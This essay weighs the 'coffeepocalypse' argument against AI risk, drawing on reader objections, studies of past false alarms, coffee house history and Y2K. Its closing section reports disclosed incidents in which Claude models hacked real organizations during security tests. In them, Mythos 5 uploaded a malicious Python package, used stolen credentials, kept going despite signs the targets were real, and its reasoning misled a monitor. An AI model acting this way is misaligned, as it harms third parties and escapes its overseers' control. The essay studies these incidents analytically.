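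The reader was quoting Alexander's own earlier essay against him. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he wrote in 2013 and reposted in 2019, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, the author of an eccentric history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander concluded that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he should ignore how convincing they sound and keep his prior. He thought that for 99% of people, 99% of the time, it is a mistake to act on every argument they can't answer.

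This is probably the best explanation of why sensible people bring up coffee. They have no rebuttal to the case for AI risk and don't believe they need one. But the essay supports dismissing that case less than the reader suggests. Alexander relied on archaeology professors, who agreed that Velikovsky was wrong, rather than on his own instincts about ancient history. Leading AI researchers disagree about AI risk, and several of them hold the strange view, so a layman has no consensus to adopt. Alexander also noted that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would ever discover that a basic, unquestioned belief was false.

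The world's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its end. One reader suggested counting near misses instead, though nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for AI. If there are about a hundred near misses at sea for every great shipwreck (a ratio the reader half remembered from a lecture), then ten near misses in a given period suggest a roughly 10% chance of a wreck.

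Readers also disagreed about how a layman with a prior of 1% should respond to the risk. One compared even this much worry to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss governs every decision. Another replied that one in a hundred is not a tiny chance. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid will hit the Earth any time soon is far lower, and people still watch for one.

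### Good stories without data

Some readers thought Alexander had left out a step. In their version, past alarms came from a faulty way of reasoning, and the alarm about AI comes from the same reasoning, so it is probably wrong too. One reader said the fault was getting attached to a good story that nobody has tested. It was plausible that violent video games would make children violent, and people wanted to regulate the games before anyone had checked. This reader said the story about AI is also plausible, and may even be true, but isn't yet a reason to act.

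This argument is better than the one Alexander attacked because it identifies a fault that worries about coffee, video games and AI supposedly share. But somebody has to show that the worries about AI really have that fault. Another reader couldn't see how the charge differed from saying that the evidence for AI risk is weak. One commenter tried to explain the difference with the example of someone who notices that cars are becoming more efficient and predicts a car that gets a million miles to the gallon. That is certainly bad reasoning, but we know it is bad because we know something about cars. To find out whether people who worry about AI are extrapolating too far, we have to examine their evidence, and once we do, the old panics add nothing to the argument. Even if their reasoning is bad, their conclusion could still be true.

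The claim that AI is dangerous is also hard to test safely. One reader pointed out that building a very capable AI to see what happens is itself the danger, so the alternative is to pay for safety research. A sceptic answered that one could say the same about demons invading through portals on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The comparison is not very close, since companies are spending billions of dollars to build more capable AI and no one is doing the same for demons.

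The reader who complained about good stories also pointed out that taking away civil liberties and going to war to stop scientific progress have a bad record of their own. This is a strong reason to be wary of drastic measures, even if the danger is real, but a much weaker reason to oppose paying for research.

### Bad forecasts and interested forecasters

Other readers took the coffee story to make a general point about prediction, that clever people keep forecasting things that don't happen, so nobody should rely on their forecasts about AI. One reader noted that Alexander's examples of tobacco and leaded petrol don't refute this, because if people failed to see those harms coming, their failure is further evidence that they predict badly.

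Disasters that nobody foresaw are no reason to feel safe, because if forecasts are worthless, so is the forecast that AI will turn out fine. One commenter went further and joked that predictions of doom should make doom seem less likely. That would be true only if people warned less often before real disasters than when no disaster followed.

A related complaint is that people who warn about AI have already been wrong several times. Alexander answered it in a later post, *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, someone is taking increasing doses of a drug whose safe dose nobody knows. You warn that 100 mg might be dangerous, and it isn't. You give the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and again nothing happens. The person decides you are a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning that something "might" happen now isn't wrong just because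 it doesn't happen.

He is right about the next dose, but the safe doses are still some evidence that the drug is harmless. Suppose you began with a 50% chance that the drug was harmless at all four doses, and a 12.5% chance for each dose that it would be the first to kill. After three safe doses, the chance that the drug is dangerous at any of the four has fallen from 50% to 20%, but the chance that the next dose will kill has risen from 12.5% to 20%. So a sceptic can reasonably become less worried overall even though the next step is more dangerous than the first one was.

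The last suggestion came from a reader who thought that Alexander had given up too soon when he noticed that global cooling isn't a technology. If you drop the word "technology", you get a rule that many people live by: threats usually come to nothing when the person describing them gains from being believed. The reader's example was Herman Melville's story "The Lightning-Rod Man", in which a salesman calls during a thunderstorm and tries to frighten a householder into buying a lightning rod. This would also explain why people seem to feel betrayed when Alexander answers with a counterexample, since they regard the rule as hard-won wisdom and he is telling them that it doesn't settle anything.

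Distrusting a salesman's warning is a useful rule when his word is the only evidence. The rule fits AI companies better than it fits one commenter, who had taken a two-thirds pay cut to work on preventing a catastrophe. Even a salesman with an obvious motive can be right about the danger, as lightning rod salesmen are when they say that lightning sets houses on fire and that their rods work.

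## What the record of past warnings shows

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says that showing false alarms outnumber missed dangers is somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle". Nobody has done the full comparison, but two studies checked how many old warnings about health and the environment were right, and neither found that alarms are nearly always false.

### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

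In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where a government had regulated something harmless. Their chapter builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They then compared each claim with recent scientific reviews, preferring those from international bodies.

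A case counted as a false positive only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk didn't exist. Four cases passed. Counting the entries in the chapter's list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
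| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, a sweetener, carried a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though the mechanism appears to be irrelevant in humans. In another of the four cases, the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation. In a third, the Department of Agriculture called for extra corn in 1971 because it expected the disease Southern corn leaf blight to return. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before.

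The fourth was swine flu. In 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people received the vaccine before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the programme caused some deaths. But as far as scientists knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the 1968 epidemic had cost $3.9 billion. Leaving aside side effects, a vaccine that could prevent another epidemic like that was worth buying if the chance of one was more than about 3.5%, so the warning could have been worth acting on even though it turned out to be false.

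Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. They may be right about regulation, but the coffeepocalypse argument is about alarms, and many alarms lead to no regulation. Their definition of a false positive excludes the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer because no regulator acted on it. It also excludes the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. But the eleven alarms that led to no regulation were not all false, since one was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

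The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless, and Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. By that standard, a false warning about cancer may stay undecided for decades. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, adds that the original paper called some risks real on weak evidence. For example, it treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin's feared risks are real. His objection seems fair for at least some entries. The chapter lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally recognized as safe.

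The share of false alarms depends heavily on how one counts the doubtful cases. If we leave out the 13 cases about partial risks and trade-offs, and count only confirmed false positives and real risks, 4 out of 32 alarms were false, or about 13%. Counting the unregulated alarms as false too gives 15 out of 43, or 35%. If the undecided cases were also all false, the share would be 47 out of 75, or 63%.

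None of these is an estimate for warnings in general, because the 88 cases aren't a random sample. Most come from a few books, several by writers who set out to expose needless scares, so false alarms are probably overrepresented. But the sample leaves out fears too silly to prompt regulation, such as bicycle face.

Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, by which they mean early warnings that nobody acted on, but their chapter doesn't count the false negatives. The agency's previous volume consisted entirely of false negatives, and when its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution, they received no suitable ones. This is weak evidence that such examples are rare, and a poor substitute for counting false positives and false negatives in the same way.

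### Mazur's 31 controversies

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair sample because he used a list that someone else had compiled. Edward Lawless had identified 31 public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, and a generation later Mazur checked how the warnings had turned out. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and X-rays among the cases. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in the magazine Resources.

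About 42% of the 31 alarms were false. If the 31 were a random sample, the overall share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%, which is too wide a range to show whether true or false alarms were more common. But it would nearly rule out a share of 90%, which is roughly what people who cite coffee need for their argument. They can reasonably object that Lawless listed only fears serious enough to become public controversies, though the fear about AI is also that serious. Hansen and Tickner took some of their cases from Mazur, so the two studies aren't independent.

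Mazur also looked for ways to tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than if they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference, so sensational coverage is no reason to dismiss warnings about AI. The other signs are mixed for AI, since many of the warnings come from leading researchers, but campaigners repeat them and the news is full of other worries about AI. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's warning about DDT was true even though she wrote as a journalist and a citizen, at a time when people were already anxious about chemicals.

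Both studies cover harms such as cancer and pollution, and neither includes dangers that nobody warned about. They undermine the claim that warnings about technology are nearly always wrong, but they can't provide a base rate for warnings of extinction.

### Were the coffee house fears foolish?

Coffee is an awkward example of a baseless fear. England's first coffee house opened in Oxford in 1650. *The Rise of the Coffeehouse Reconsidered* (Cowan 2004) describes how coffee houses soon became the main places where people read and argued about the news. Charles II discussed closing them in 1666, but a minister objected that coffee brought in tax revenue and that the king's friends also spoke freely there.

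On 29 December 1675, Charles II ordered a ban on coffee houses starting 10 January. In *A Proclamation for the Suppression of Coffee-Houses*, he complained that they attracted "Idle and disaffected persons", wasted tradesmen's time and spread false reports. The coffee sellers petitioned him, and his legal advisers couldn't agree on whether he had the power to cancel valid licences. Two days before the start date, he postponed the ban for six months, and it never took effect.

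The problem the king saw was real. In October 1676 the government gave up a naval expedition against the pirates of Algiers because news of it had leaked to the coffee houses. A month later, the secretary of state learned that two of his own clerks had been passing information about foreign affairs to the writers of coffee house newsletters. James II tried to keep unofficial newspapers out of coffee houses in October 1688, shortly before he lost his throne in the Glorious Revolution.

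In a footnote to his post, Alexander says that the fear of revolution came true, because organizing in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. A famous French example is Camille Desmoulins, who called Parisians to arms outside the Café de Foy two days before the fall of the Bastille. The claim about the Glorious Revolution is plausible but harder to establish. Cowan shows that coffee houses spread criticism of the crown, but James might have lost his throne without them, since William of Orange had invaded with an army. Cowan also argues against treating coffee houses as simply opposed to the state, because local magistrates licensed them and parish officials held meetings in them.

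The blogger algon33 extends the point to other inventions in *The Doomers Were Right*. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorizing long poems. The essay adds that television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works, though it gives no evidence for this. It grants that most of these changes were worth having on balance, but notes that the people who warned about them might disagree.

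This is a good reply to anyone who thinks past critics of technology were fools. It does less to support warnings of extinction, because predicting social change is different from predicting catastrophe. Societies lost some skills and trades, gained others and carried on. The essay also shows why any count of false alarms depends partly on judgement. The same worried person might have said both "coffee shops will ferment rebels", which was roughly true, and "coffee shops will destroy society", which was false.

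### Trains, electricity, the collider and Y2K

Sarah Guo's remark that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world seems false if taken literally. Some Victorian doctors thought the motion of trains might injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws put "insane persons" in separate carriages. Fear of electricity was often sensible. In 1889, New Yorkers saw a lineman, John Feeks, electrocuted among the overhead wires, and they demanded that the companies bury the wires. But there is no sign that any credible expert described a way for trains or electricity to kill everyone. These examples show that people feared new technology, but they are almost no evidence of how reliable expert warnings of extinction are.

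The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a closer match, because some people did say it would destroy the Earth. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he feared it might create a black hole. He had a minor in physics and had worked in nuclear medicine, while specialists in the relevant fields agreed that the machine was safe. This false alarm is a good reason to distrust amateurs when experts contradict them, but some of the people warning about AI are leading experts in the field.

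Very little went wrong when 1999 became 2000, but that doesn't by itself show that the warnings about the Y2K bug were false, because a true warning that people acted on would have ended the same way. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared that banks, power grids and other systems would fail when the year changed. Programmers spent years fixing the software, and governments spent billions of dollars. Many people remember this as a panic over nothing. Sceptics point out that some countries did much less to prepare and also had few failures, so part of the spending was probably unnecessary.

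A true warning can look false if people act on it and prevent the harm, and this can distort the whole record. Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings are true, and people prevent the harm in 30 of those cases. Harm then follows only 10 warnings, so anyone who judges by results will think 90 were false when only 60 were. Something like this seems to have happened with the ozone layer. Critics cited it as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as a real risk, and governments had agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

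### Why survival is weak evidence

Every past prediction of human extinction has been false, but if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Suppose you don't know whether each major new technology has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving twenty of them would be about 98% in the first case and 12% in the second, so survival would normally favor the lower risk by about 8 to 1. But only survivors can ask the question, and they would observe no extinction in either case. On this view, the likelihood ratio is 1, so survival is not evidence about the risk.

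Philosophers disagree about this view. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that past technologies weren't very dangerous. It would still be weak evidence about advanced AI if AI differs from those technologies in the ways people fear.

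Evidence from elsewhere can sometimes avoid the problem. Physicists who studied the collider's safety noted that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on Earth for billions of years. But any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even if its survival was luck, so the physicists also pointed to dense stars that such collisions would have destroyed if they were dangerous. No comparable evidence exists for AI, because nobody can observe other planets where it has been built. A study like Mazur's also avoids the problem, because smaller disasters leave survivors who can count them, but it covers much lesser harms.

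### Evidence from AI itself

GPT-2 was a false alarm about AI itself. OpenAI held the model back for fear of misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, went to an OpenAI dinner about the model to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still thinks the worries about GPT-2 were unfounded, but he says he was "right for the wrong reasons", since the model was harmless only because it was incompetent. He now thinks the people who said that later models could do harm were right. He wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic.

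AI models are now capable enough that incompetence is no longer much of a safeguard, so safety depends more on whether developers can control what they do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) provides some direct evidence about that control. It disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

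In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, but it changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

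The configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there.

These incidents support one premise of the case for AI existential risk, that developers can't yet reliably control capable systems. Anthropic's testing before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In a later replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behavior.

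The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. People had told the models to carry out a hacking exercise and had removed the usual safeguards. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no coordination between models and no attempt to avoid oversight. A far more capable system might still do enormous harm just by pursuing its task this recklessly. But one would also expect serious accidents when testing an ordinary new technology that people will eventually learn to control. The incidents should therefore raise estimates of extinction risk somewhat, and they should matter most to people who had assumed that AI systems do only what their developers intend.
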